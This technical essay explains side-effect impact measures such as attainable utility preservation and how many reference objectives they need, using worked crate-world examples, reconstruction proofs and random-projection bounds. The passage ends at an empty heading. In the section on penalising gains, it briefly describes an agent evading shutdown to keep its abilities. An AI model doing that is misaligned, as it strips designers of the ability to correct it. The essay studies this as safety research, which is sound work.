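# How many reference objectives are needed to capture an agent's impact on the world

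## Impact as a change in what an agent can achieve

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not call for. An impact measure quantifies such changes, and the designer subtracts the result from the agent's reward to discourage needless disruption. Several impact measures compare what the agent could achieve after an action with what it could have achieved by doing nothing. They make this comparison under a set of goals, called reference objectives, that serve no other purpose. Determining how many reference objectives a designer needs takes both mathematics and experiments.

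In the usual example, described by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over if that is the quickest route. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every such disruption. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, similarly argued that designers often know what they want done but cannot list everything they want left alone. Researchers now study the problem in language-model agents too. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether such agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals when the task objectives never mention the harm.

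### A world with three states

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, has the terms needed to state this idea exactly. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. An action moves the world from one state to the next, possibly with some randomness. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and a reward function assigns a number to every state (or, in some versions, to every pair of state and action). Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the current state and action.

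A toy world with three states can illustrate the remaining points. A crate stands in the centre of a room, at the side, or in a corner. From the centre, a robot can push the crate to the side, push it into the corner, or wait. From the side, it can push the crate back to the centre or wait. Once the crate is in the corner, the robot cannot get behind it to push it out. The example ignores the robot's position and assumes that the outcome of every action is certain.

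Later rewards count for less because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The value of a state under a given policy is the average discounted total reward that the policy collects starting from that state. The optimal value is the value under the best policy for the given reward function. Turner and colleagues also call it the attainable utility.

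Suppose an objective gives a reward of 1 for every step the crate spends in the centre. If the crate is already there, the robot waits and the optimal value is 10. If the crate is at the side, the robot needs one step to push it back, and the optimal value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the crate is in the corner, the optimal value is 0. The table adds two more objectives of the same kind.

| The objective pays 1 while the crate is | Optimal value from the centre | From the side | From the corner |
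|---|---|---|---|
| in the centre | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| at the side | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| in the corner | 9 | 8.1 | 10 |

### Prospects instead of parts

A more obvious measure of impact would count the parts of the state that differ from before. In the toy world, that count is the same for both pushes, since each moves one crate to one new place. Turner and colleagues gave this as a reason to distrust penalties on state change, which do not distinguish moving a box from wedging it irreversibly in a corner. Amodei and colleagues had raised other objections. An agent penalized for every departure from the initial state will resist changes it did not cause, including natural ones and the actions of other agents. The count also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan is constant under one description and constantly changing under another.

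The crate has a precedent in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test worlds. In one of them, the agent must push a box out of the way to reach its goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can later push it back. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that penalising the agent for losing access to the starting state does not distinguish between these routes. After pushing the box back, the agent stands on the other side of it, so neither route allows a return to the exact starting state, and both receive the maximum penalty. Their proposed measure, relative reachability, averages the loss of access over all states. It gives the corner route a larger penalty because that route cuts off every state in which the box is somewhere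 else.

Optimal values extend this from reaching states to achieving goals of any kind. In the table, wedging the crate in the corner reduces the optimal values for two of the three objectives to 0, while pushing it to the side changes each value by at most 1. That limit follows from a bound proved by Turner and colleagues for rewards between 0 and 1. If the agent can reliably travel between two states in at most m steps in either direction, the optimal values of those states differ by at most (1 − γ^m)/(1 − γ) for every objective. With one step each way and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1. If the agent can't get back, the difference can be as large as 10.

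So no objective can give an easily reversed action a high impact score. But an irreversible action can still score low under some objectives, such as the third one in the table, where the irreversible push changes the optimal value by only 1.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used examples from a factory to argue that keeping arbitrary goals within reach should also protect the goal that the designer had in mind but failed to write down. Spilling paint hampers the many objectives that involve a clean floor, and damaging a machine hampers every objective that needs its products. The designer's real objective is probably among those affected, so an agent that avoids such damage for the sake of other objectives is likely to spare the real one too. The argument relies on the premise that, in the world, optimal values for different objectives tend to rise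 and fall together. If they did not, preserving a few unrelated abilities would do little to protect the designer's objective.

### The penalty, worked by hand

*Conservative Agency* introduced a method on this basis, attainable utility preservation (AUP). For each reference objective i the method needs a function Q_i(s, a), the discounted reward that the agent can collect for that objective if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. It also needs a no-op, an action that amounts to doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues describe the no-op as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. (A designer can compare actions with something other than a no-op, and the choice affects behaviour.) With k reference objectives, Turner and colleagues write the agent's new reward as

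R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/k) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

where R is the task reward, the sum runs over the k objectives, and λ is a weight that the designer sets.

This example uses the first two objectives in the table, so k = 2, and starts with the crate in the centre. For the first objective, waiting is worth 1 now plus 0.9 × 10 later, for a total of 10. Pushing the crate into the corner is worth 1 now and nothing later, a change of 9. For the second objective, waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and pushing the crate into the corner is worth 0, a change of 8.1. The average change is 8.55. Pushing the crate to the side instead gives a change of 0.9 for each objective, so the average is also 0.9.

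Suppose the task gives a one-time reward of 1 for the push into the corner, which clears the shorter path, or 0.9 for the push to the side. Without the penalty, the agent chooses the corner. With the penalty at λ = 0.1, the total is 1 − 0.855 = 0.145 for the corner and 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81 for the side, so the agent chooses the side.

The weight λ lets a large task reward override the penalty, which a flat prohibition would not allow. Krakovna and colleagues contrast breaking the vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. A robot can take a little longer and walk around a vase, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A sensible λ stops the robot from breaking the vase while still letting it break the eggs.

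The vertical bars in the formula mean that it penalizes gains in ability as much as losses, even though nobody minds if the agent becomes better at the right objective. Turner and colleagues defended this in *Conservative Agency* with the example of an off-switch. An agent that evades shutdown keeps its ability to pursue almost any objective, which it would have lost by doing nothing, and its designers have more trouble correcting it. A penalty on losses alone would not register the evasion.

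Versions of AUP scale the penalty differently. *Conservative Agency* adds up the changes and divides by a scale term, which in most of its experiments is the total of the no-op values. In the toy world, that gives 17.1/18.1 (about 0.94) for the corner and 1.8/18.1 (about 0.10) for the side. With either averaging or dividing by the total, a bigger set of objectives does not in itself mean a bigger penalty. Extra objectives only change which effects count and how much. A more recent descendant, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), replaces the Q_i with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the weight during operation instead of fixing λ beforehand.

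The choice of objectives can reverse the outcome. Suppose the designer had used only the third objective, which gives reward while the crate is in the corner. Waiting is worth 8.1, the push into the corner 9, and the push to the side 7.29. The changes relative to waiting are 0.9 and 0.81, almost the same. After the penalty, the push into the corner scores 0.91 and the push to the side about 0.82, so the agent wedges the crate in the corner. Either of the other two objectives would have prevented this on its own.

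### Visit vectors and the successor representation

When the agent's policy is fixed, a single table gives its value under every objective. The table is made up of visit vectors, each of which lists the discounted number of steps the policy spends in each state from a given starting state. For example, if the policy is to push the crate to the side and leave it there, a crate that starts in the centre spends the present step there and every later step at the side. The visit vector is then (1, 9, 0), in the order centre, side, corner. The entries of any visit vector add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

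*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy's value using its visit vector and a reward vector r, which has one entry per state. Multiplying each entry of the visit vector by the matching entry of r and adding the results gives the value. For rewards of 2 in the centre, −1 at the side and 5 in the corner, the example policy has value 1 × 2 + 9 × (−1) + 0 × 5 = −7.

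Stacking the visit vectors for all starting states gives the successor representation, which goes back to Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Let P be the matrix of the policy's transition probabilities, with one row for each present state and one column for each next state. Then P² gives the probabilities two steps ahead, P³ three steps ahead, and so on. Discounting and adding, as Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, set out, gives

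I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)^-1

where I is the identity matrix. For the policy above, the rows are (1, 9, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). Conventions vary slightly. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, start counting one step later and obtain P(I − γP)^-1. In either convention the matrix contains no rewards. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) stresses the practical benefit: given the matrix, an agent can quickly recompute the value function for any new reward function.

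Optimal values are harder, because the best policy depends on the objective. From the centre, the robot's deterministic policies produce four visit vectors: (10, 0, 0) for waiting, (1, 9, 0) for the side, (1, 0, 9) for the corner, and roughly (5.3, 4.7, 0) for pushing the crate back and forth. The optimal value is the largest of their four products with r. For the rewards 2, −1 and 5, the products are 20, −7, 47 and about 5.8, so the optimal value is 47. Because of the maximum, optimal values also don't generally add when objectives are added. An objective that pays 1 only in the centre has optimal value 10, and one that pays 1 only at the side has 9, but an objective that pays 1 in both places has 10, not 19.

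### What each objective costs

AUP uses optimal values, and the agent has to learn a separate Q_i from experience for each term in the penalty. In *Conservative Agency*, the agent updates every Q_i and its main value function at each learning step, which makes 31 updates with the default of 30 objectives. These updates take little compute in worlds with dozens of states, where each Q_i fits in a small table.

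The 2020 experiments by Turner and colleagues used SafeLife, a game on a large grid with billions of possible states. They trained a separate neural network for each reference objective, for one million steps each. A run with one reference objective took 8 GPU-hours, compared with 6 for the same learning algorithm without a penalty, though some of the difference came from preprocessing. Training networks for eight objectives would take eight million steps, about twice the 3.9 million that the agent then spent learning the task under the penalty.

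Relative reachability is an extreme case that uses, in effect, one objective per state. Computing it directly means covering every pair of states, n² of them in a world with n states, which is infeasible for SafeLife. A single objective takes the least computation, but one drawn at random from the three in the crate world leads to the wrong push a third of the time. Published experiments with AUP have used between 1 and 30 objectives, in worlds with dozens to billions of states. How few objectives are enough, and what does that number depend on?

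## What counts as enough, and how many objectives determine everything

The number of reference objectives a designer needs depends on their purpose. In the crate world, one well-chosen objective keeps the robot from wedging the crate in the corner, but the designer needs three to work out every possible move from optimal values. In larger worlds the two numbers can differ by much more, and we may learn little about one from a result about the other.

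### Four standards

Suppose a designer cares about some class of objectives, such as every reward function with rewards between 0 and 1, and picks k reference objectives. There are at least four senses in which that set could be enough:

- It *reconstructs* the world if only one environment fits the k reward functions and their optimal values.
- It *measures* impact if, for every change the agent could make, the average change in optimal value over the k objectives stays within a stated factor of the average over the whole class.
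- It *detects* consequential changes, meaning those that greatly alter the optimal value of at least some objectives in the class, if each one moves the optimal value of some reference objective past a stated threshold.
- It *protects* the designer if a small measured change implies a small loss for the designer's true objective, which the agent does not know. This can hold on average over the objectives the designer might have, or for the worst of them.

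Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, defines a natural target for the second standard, the attainable utility distance. For two states x and y, it is the average of |V_R(x) − V_R(y)| over a chosen distribution of reward functions R, where V_R is the optimal value function for R. If the distribution is continuous, this distance is 0 only when x and y are the same state. Turner treats the AUP penalty as an estimate of this distance computed from a sample of k objectives.

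In the crate world, whether a set of objectives is enough depends on the standard. Suppose the class contains only the three indicator objectives, each of which pays 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9 as before. Moving the crate from the centre to the corner changes their optimal values by 10, 9 and 1, an average of 6.7. Moving it to the side changes them by 1, 1 and 0.9, an average of just under 1. The table below uses a factor of 2 for measuring and a threshold of 2 for detecting. A set counts as protective if a measured change below 2 always means a loss below 2 for each of the three objectives.

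| Reference objectives | Reconstruct | Measure | Detect | Protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, paying 1 in the corner and 0 elsewhere | No | No | No | No |
| One, paying 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All three indicator objectives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three, each paying 1 in one state and 0.9 elsewhere | Yes | No | No | No |

Under the centre objective, the push into the corner scores 10 and the push to the side scores 1, which is reasonably close to the averages for the class. But the objective's optimal values would be the same if the crate could not enter the corner, because the robot never makes that push when pursuing this objective.

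The last row has the opposite problem. Rescaling the rewards so that each is at least 0.9 adds 9 to every optimal value and shrinks every difference to a tenth of its size. Anyone with the exact numbers can still recover the original values, but pushing the crate into the corner now changes no optimal value by more than 1. So with the earlier task rewards and λ = 0.1, the robot would wedge the crate in the corner. A designer who noticed the shrinkage could compensate by raising λ tenfold.

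### Protection on average and at worst

The average and worst-case versions of protection are very different. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) supports the average version. It considers an agent that learns the true objective only after a delay, and concludes that the agent should meanwhile stay able to complete a wide range of plausible objectives.

For the worst case, Turner uses proportional regret, the share of the attainable range that a policy gives up. If V* is the highest value any policy could collect for the true objective, V_min the lowest, and V the value the agent's policy collects, then proportional regret is (V* − V)/(V* − V_min). It runs from 0 to 1. Reversing the sign of every reward swaps the best and worst policies, so a policy with a regret of 0.2 for one objective has a regret of 0.8 for its opposite. If the true objective could be either,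 any policy that cannot learn which it is has a worst-case regret of at least 1/2, no matter how many reference objectives were used to train it.

Correcting the agent later limits regret if the agent can still return to where it started. Suppose the designers can, after t steps, replace the agent's policy with the best one, and the agent can always get back to its starting state within m more steps. Turner proved that proportional regret is then at most 1 − γ^(t+m) for every objective. After one push to the side, the crate is one push away from the centre, so the bound is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. After a push into the corner, a designer who wanted the crate in the centre has a proportional regret of 1.

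Turner also describes a world in which the agent must first choose irreversibly between two branches. If one possible objective favours the first branch and another favours the second, the worst-case regret is 1 whatever the agent does, even when one branch leaves more options open. No number of reference objectives can reduce that regret.

### Recovering the map from n objectives

Reconstruction has the cleanest mathematics of the four. Turner proved that in a finite, deterministic world, reward functions and their optimal values determine which states lead directly to which. For a world with n states, the proof needs only the n indicator objectives, each of which rewards a single state.

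Write V_t(s) for the optimal value, starting from state s, of the objective that pays 1 in state t. If s and t are different, the best plan is to get to t as quickly as possible and then carry on in the best way from there. When the shortest route takes d steps, this gives V_t(s) = γ^d V_t(t). When there is no route, V_t(s) = 0. Since V_t(t) is at least 1, and γ^d shrinks as d grows, s leads directly to t exactly when

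V_t(s) = γV_t(t).

The remaining question is whether t has a self-loop, meaning that the agent can stay in t. If the shortest path from t back to itself takes c steps, the agent collects 1 + γ^c + γ^(2c) + … = 1/(1 − γ^c). Staying put corresponds to c = 1, so t has a self-loop exactly when V_t(t) = 1/(1 − γ).

In the crate world, V_t(t) is 10 for all three states, which equals 1/(1 − 0.9), so the crate can stay in each of them. An objective one move away therefore has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. From the centre, the side and corner objectives both have a value of 9, so the crate can move directly to either. From the side, the centre objective has a value of 9, but the corner objective has a value of only 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, so the corner is two moves away. From the corner, the other two objectives have a value of 0, so the crate cannot leave. The entire map can be recovered from these values.

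An observer who doesn't know γ can also find it by dividing the second-highest value for the centre objective by the highest, which gives 9/10. The observer can't tell from the values what the actions are called or whether two actions do the same thing. The observer also has to know which reward function goes with which values. Turner gives an example with γ = 0.5, in which a state has a value of 1.5. The state's reward could be 1 and the next state's value 1, or its reward could be 0.8 and the next state's value 1.4.

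### How few objectives could do it

Reconstruction needs at least as many objectives as the largest number of successors of any branching state, meaning a state with at least two successors. An observer can detect a move from optimal values only if it is the single best move for at least one reference objective. Suppose a branching state has d successors and the designer has fewer than d objectives. If we choose one best successor for each objective, at least one successor remains unchosen. Deleting the move to it leaves an optimal plan in place for every objective and cannot create a better one, so the optimal values stay the same and an observer cannot tell whether the move exists. The centre of the crate world has three successors, so three objectives are necessary as well as sufficient there.

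In larger worlds, there is a wide gap between this limit and n. On a 100-by-100 grid where the agent can stay put or step to any of four neighbouring squares, the limit is 5, while there are 10,000 indicator objectives. The true minimum is close to 5 if the designer can choose reward functions with full knowledge of the grid, because any list of numbers, one per state, is the optimal value function of some reward function. The reward at each state is that state's number minus γ times the highest number among its successors. The designer can therefore pick convenient values first and calculate the rewards from them.

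Two objectives are enough to determine where every room leads in a one-way ring of 100 rooms, numbered in order. Suppose each room's optimal value is its number under the first objective and minus its number under the second. From the reward and value in room 7, an observer can compute the value of its best successor. Under the first objective this is 8, so room 7 leads to room 8 and to no higher-numbered room. Under the second it is −8, so room 7 leads to no room numbered below 8. The same calculation works for the other 99 rooms.

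A similar construction uses six objectives for a square grid of any size. Four have optimal values that rise steadily towards the right, left, top and bottom, with each direction turned by the same small angle to break ties. Together they identify every square's neighbours. Of the other two, one gives high values to the black squares of a chequerboard and the other to the white squares, which confirms that the agent can stay put.

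These examples show that exact reconstruction does not always need more objectives in a larger world, but they would make poor safety measures. Designing the objectives requires the map that they are supposed to reveal. With rewards between 0 and 1, neighbouring squares on a large grid would also differ so little in value that small learning errors could spoil the reconstruction.

### Uncertain outcomes and fixed policies

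Turner's theorem fails when actions have uncertain outcomes, and the counterexample is easy to adapt to the crate. In this version, the robot has another move from the centre, a careless shove that sends the crate to the side with probability p and into the corner otherwise. The value of the shove is a weighted average of the values of the two deliberate pushes, so it never exceeds the better one. Every objective therefore has the same optimal value whether p is 0.1 or 0.9, and whether or not the shove exists, so even infinitely many reference objectives could not distinguish these cases.

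The difficulty comes from taking the best action, and it disappears when the policy is fixed. Let M be the policy's successor representation, and let R be a matrix whose columns are n linearly independent reward functions (none is a weighted sum of the others). The values form the matrix V = MR, which gives M = VR^-1. Since M = (I − γP)^-1, the policy's transition matrix is

P = (I − M^-1)/γ.

For the policy that pushes the crate to the side and leaves it there, M has rows (1, 9, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). The rows of its inverse are (1, −0.9, 0), (0, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1). Subtracting the inverse from the identity matrix and dividing by 0.9 gives the rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). As expected, a crate in the centre moves to the side, and a crate anywhere else stays where it is.

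Strictly, n − 1 objectives are enough here. An objective that gives a reward of 1 everywhere has a value of 1/(1 − γ) under any policy, so its values are already known. With fewer than n − 1, different probabilities can fit the same values. For instance, if three states have values of 0, 5 and 10, an average next value of 5 could come from always moving to the middle state or from moving to each of the other two half the time.

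This calculation recovers only the transitions that one policy produces. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what it takes to cover every action. They considered the models that produce the same one-step value updates as the true model for a chosen set of policies and functions. With n states, A actions, m suitably independent policies and k independent functions, the transition probabilities of these models span at most n(nA − mk) dimensions. For 100 states, 4 actions and 100 functions, the bound is 30,000 dimensions with one policy and 0 with four, which leaves only the true model.

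AUP has this richer information because its Q-values cover every action, including those the agent would never choose. The result from Grimm and colleagues therefore implies that n reference objectives determine even uncertain outcomes, provided that their optimal value functions are linearly independent. The careless shove is easy to detect from its Q-value for the centre objective, which is 1 + 0.9 × 9p = 1 + 8.1p and so gives p directly.

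If the designer already knows that every outcome is certain, Q-values for a single objective can be enough to identify the state each action leads to. The corner objective's optimal values are 9 from the centre, 8.1 from the side and 10 from the corner, so each action's Q-value matches only one state. But the same objective failed when used alone in the penalty, which uses only the sizes of the changes in Q-values and not the information they hold about where each action leads.

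Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, recovered transition probabilities from an agent's choices instead of its values. They considered goals that consist of up to N subgoals in order, or of alternatives between such sequences. When the agent decides which of two sequences to attempt, its choice carries information about which is more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices gives an estimate of each transition probability. Suppose the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in estimating a probability P is then at most

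√(2P(1 − P)/((N − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, an optimal agent (δ = 0) and N = 101, this is about 0.07. By contrast, goals that the agent must achieve in its next step reveal nothing useful about the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) instead uses sets of goals that each isolate one transition.

Sequences of goals can therefore recover probabilities that optimal values leave undetermined. But Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from every state to every other state. Designers of impact measures worry most about irreversible changes, and this assumption excludes every world that contains one, including the crate world, where nothing leads out of the corner.

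### A summary that works for every reward

A designer might want a compact summary, rather than a map, from which to predict the optimal values for any objective. Forward-backward representations, a learning method with this aim, compress each reward function into d numbers and predict its optimal values from them. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026), Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach proved that this can be exact for all rewards only if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. The bound counts pairs because their rewards can depend on the action. When rewards depend only on the state, the same argument gives a lower bound of n.

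The proof compares the ranks of matrices, where rank is the number of independent directions a matrix contains. A square matrix with an inverse has the highest rank possible for its size, and Zheng and colleagues show that every policy's successor matrix has an inverse. The method is meant to write that matrix, up to a rescaling of its columns, as a product of two matrices that share only d dimensions, and such a product has a rank of at most d.

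This is consistent with the ring of rooms, where two objectives were enough to determine the map. Someone with the map can compute the values for any objective by planning. But the ring's successor matrix has rank 100, so an exact forward-backward representation needs 100 numbers per reward function.

According to Zheng and colleagues, a smaller d makes the error arbitrarily large for some rewards. The compression is linear, so reducing a long list of rewards to fewer numbers must turn some nonzero reward function into a list of zeros, for which the method predicts a value of 0 everywhere. The true optimal values are not all 0, and multiplying the rewards by a million multiplies those values by a million. The prediction stays at 0, so the error grows by the same factor.

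Multiplying all rewards by a million only changes the units, so that last step makes the result sound more alarming than it is. An impact measure normally uses rewards of a fixed size, so the useful question is how large the error can be when the largest reward, positive or negative, has size 1.

Two elementary bounds answer this for a reward function that the compression turns into zeros. No optimal value can be larger in size than 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9 a prediction of 0 is wrong by at most 10. For the lower bound, note that each reward equals the current value minus γ times the average value one step later. If every value were smaller in size than 1/(1 + γ), every reward would be smaller than 1. At least one state-action pair must therefore have an error of 1/1.9 or more, about 0.53. (These figures use the ordinary discounted total. Zheng and colleagues multiply values by 1 − γ, which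 would divide both figures by 10.)

The error falls between 0.53 and 10, depending on which rewards the compression loses. On a path that the agent cannot leave, a reward that alternates between 1 and −1 is worth only 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … = 0.53 at the start, because the gains and losses nearly cancel. A reward of 1 throughout a region where the agent can stay forever is worth 10. A summary that loses only the alternating rewards has errors of about a twentieth of the largest possible value. It may need far fewer than n numbers, and the number it needs at a given tolerance is its effective dimension. A summary that loses the constant reward assigns a value of zero to a region worth 10. The rank theorem applies equally to both summaries.

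## Random objectives when behaviour is held fixed

If one policy stays fixed and only the objectives vary, the value of a state is the dot product of its visit vector and the reward vector, with no maximum over policies. This simplifies AUP, which uses optimal values, but it gives exact error rates for k objectives drawn at random.

### Each objective as a random projection

Take two states x and y with visit vectors m_x and m_y, and let Δ = m_x − m_y. For a reward vector r, the difference in value between the states is

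V(x) − V(y) = Δ · r.

If the designer draws each entry of r independently from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then any weighted sum of these entries is also normal, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights. The difference in value therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation |Δ|, the Euclidean length of Δ, so |Δ| is the typical size of the shift in value. Each reference objective measures Δ along one random direction, which is called a random projection.

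In the crate world, suppose the policy is to push the crate to the side and leave it there. Its visit vectors are (1, 9, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10) starting from the centre, side and corner. Between centre and side, Δ is (1, −1, 0) and the typical shift is √2, about 1.4. Between centre and corner, Δ is (1, 9, −10) and the typical shift is √182, about 13.5. Under a single random objective, the push into the corner is usually the larger change, but about 6% of the time the push to the side is larger.

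The rewards need not average 0. All visit vectors have the same total, so the entries of Δ add up to 0, and adding a constant to all the rewards does not change the shift. Rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 therefore act like rewards drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. Their standard deviation is 0.29, so every typical shift is multiplied by 0.29.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

How many random objectives preserve the distances between all n visit vectors at once? William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved the central result in 1984. Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, gave a version with an explicit constant. Choose a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, and let

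k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

Then for any n points, in a space of any dimension, there is a map f into k dimensions such that every pair of points u and v satisfies

(1 − ε)|u − v|² ≤ |f(u) − f(v)|² ≤ (1 + ε)|u − v|².

The points are the visit vectors, and f maps each one to the state's values under the k objectives, each divided by √k. The squared distance between two mapped points is then the average squared change in value over the k objectives. Dasgupta and Gupta projected onto a random subspace, but independent Gaussian rewards give the same constant, as Rojo and Nguyen (2010) explain in *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*.

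The proof begins with a single pair of states. Dividing each objective's change in value by |Δ| gives k independent standard normal numbers, whose squares average 1 in the long run. To bound the chance of a high average, take the exponential of s times the sum of squares, for some small positive s, and apply Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its mean. With the best choice of s, the chance that the average is above 1 + ε is at most

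exp(−(k/2)(ε − ln(1 + ε))) ≤ exp(−(k/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3)).

The same bound covers averages below 1 − ε. When k has the size stated in the lemma, each of these two probabilities is at most 1/n², so a given pair fails with probability at most 2/n². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 1 − 1/n. This is less than 1, so some draw of k objectives works for every pair.

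With ε = 0.5, a world with n states requires 48 ln n objectives. That is about 332 objectives for 1,000 states and about 995 for a billion, so a million times as many states requires only three times as many objectives. The tolerance applies to squared distances, so the distances themselves are at most 29% too short or 22% too long.

The proof guarantees only a 1/n probability that a single draw succeeds. Dasgupta and Gupta suggest repeating the draw, but a designer could not recognise a good draw without already knowing the true distances. Making a single draw reliable does not take many more objectives. By the same tail bound, k ≥ 2 ln(n²/δ)/(ε²/2 − ε³/3) is enough to keep the probability of failure at or below δ. A 99% chance of success then takes 443 objectives for 1,000 states and 1,106 for a billion.

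Rojo and Nguyen's criterion, which uses the exact distribution of the sum of squares, reduces the 332 objectives to 238. The rewards also don't have to be Gaussian. Garivier and Pilliat (2024), in *On Sparsity and Sub-Gaussianity in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved that a family of distributions, including the uniform distribution, has the same guarantee once scaled to variance 1. Their slightly looser formula gives 590 objectives for a 99% chance with 1,000 states.

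The lemma is of little use in small worlds, because n − 1 linearly independent objectives already determine everything about a fixed policy. With ε = 0.5, the lemma requires more than n − 1 objectives whenever the world has fewer than 270 states. For the crate world it requires 53, although two are enough. A tighter tolerance raises this threshold. At ε = 0.1, the lemma requires 5,921 random objectives for a world with 1,000 states, while 999 linearly independent objectives would give an exact answer.

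Better mathematics cannot remove this limit for arbitrary sets of points. *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) completed the proof that the number of dimensions needed in the worst case is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of d, n − 1 and ln(2 + ε²n)/ε², where d is the dimension of the original space. Jain's map is linear, so its rows could serve as reward functions. But the map depends on the points, so a designer would need the visit vectors before choosing the objectives.

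Preserving distances within a tolerance also does not preserve their order. In *Exact Limits of Random Projections for Preserving Geometry*, Sao (2026) found that, for points drawn from a Gaussian distribution, a cloud of points drawn independently of the originals can satisfy the Johnson–Lindenstrauss bound. In high dimensions, all distances in such a cloud are nearly equal, so another cloud of the same size matches them closely. Sao also showed that a projection can satisfy the bound while the average correlation between the old and new rankings of distances vanishes. The loss of order matters for an agent that chooses the action with the smallest penalty whenever several actions have similar typical shifts.

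### Measuring a change and noticing it

AUP averages absolute changes, not squared ones. For a normal variable with standard deviation |Δ|, the absolute value has mean √(2/π)|Δ|, about 0.80|Δ|, and standard deviation √(1 − 2/π)|Δ|, about 0.60|Δ|. Averaging over k objectives keeps the mean and divides the standard deviation by √k. The typical error, as a share of the true average, is

√(π/2 − 1)/√k ≈ 0.76/√k.

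The error is 76% with one objective, 34% with five and 14% with 30. Halving it takes four times as many objectives, regardless of the number of states. Whether an error of 34% matters depends on the actions being compared. The two pushes of the crate differ by a factor of nearly ten, so the estimates can be well off and still rank them correctly. But five objectives would often misorder two actions whose typical shifts differed by only a tenth.

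Detecting a change takes far fewer objectives. Suppose the designer sets a threshold at a tenth of a change's typical shift and counts the change as detected if any objective moves past it. One objective misses the change if a standard normal number falls between −0.1 and 0.1, which happens 8% of the time. Five independent objectives all miss it about 3 times in a million. If the threshold applies to the average over the five objectives, as would be natural for AUP, the miss rate rises to about 8 in 100,000.

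With five objectives, a designer can be almost certain of noticing a change but still be unable to estimate its size to within a third. However, these miss rates apply only to changes whose typical shift is at least ten times the threshold. A designer normally fixes one threshold for all changes, and some consequential changes have a very small typical shift.

### Dilution

Imagine a building of sealed rooms with m spots in each. At every step, the policy moves the agent to a random spot in its current room. With γ = 0.9, a visit vector consists of 1 for the present spot plus 9/m for every spot in the room, including the present one. Moving the agent to a different spot in the same room makes no difference after the present step, while moving it to another room is permanent. The typical shifts for independent Gaussian rewards are:

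| Spots per room | Move within the room | Permanent move to another room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 14.1 |
| 20 | 1.41 | 3.45 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.41 | 1.42 |

An objective that gives a reward of 1 throughout the first room and 0 elsewhere loses its entire value of 10 when the agent leaves, however large the room is. With independent random rewards, the loss depends on the room's size. Apart from the present step, a spot's value is 9 times the average reward in its room. The average of m independent rewards has a standard deviation of 1/√m, so the lasting effect of leaving shrinks at that rate. In the largest rooms, leaving permanently therefore changes the value of a random objective barely more than taking a step within the room.

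Solving this with more objectives of the same kind takes a very large number of them, since they only measure the typical shift more precisely. In the last row of the table, the two shifts differ by half a percent, and the typical error of the average does not fall to that level until k exceeds 20,000.

Changing how the designer draws the rewards works much better. If all the spots in a room share one random reward, the permanent move has a typical shift of 14.1 for any m, and the move within the room has a shift of 0. This requires the designer to know which states belong together.

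Objectives that reward only a few states have the opposite weakness, because they can miss a change confined to a few states. Garivier and Pilliat found that projections whose entries are mostly 0 approximately preserve distances if the share of nonzero entries, multiplied by the effective number of nonzero entries in the difference between each pair of vectors, is large enough. Every Gaussian objective responds to the move within a room, which changes the visits to just two states. An indicator objective has a single nonzero entry, so in a world with 1,000 states, 30 of them drawn at random all miss the move about 94% of the time.

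### Recovering the leading directions

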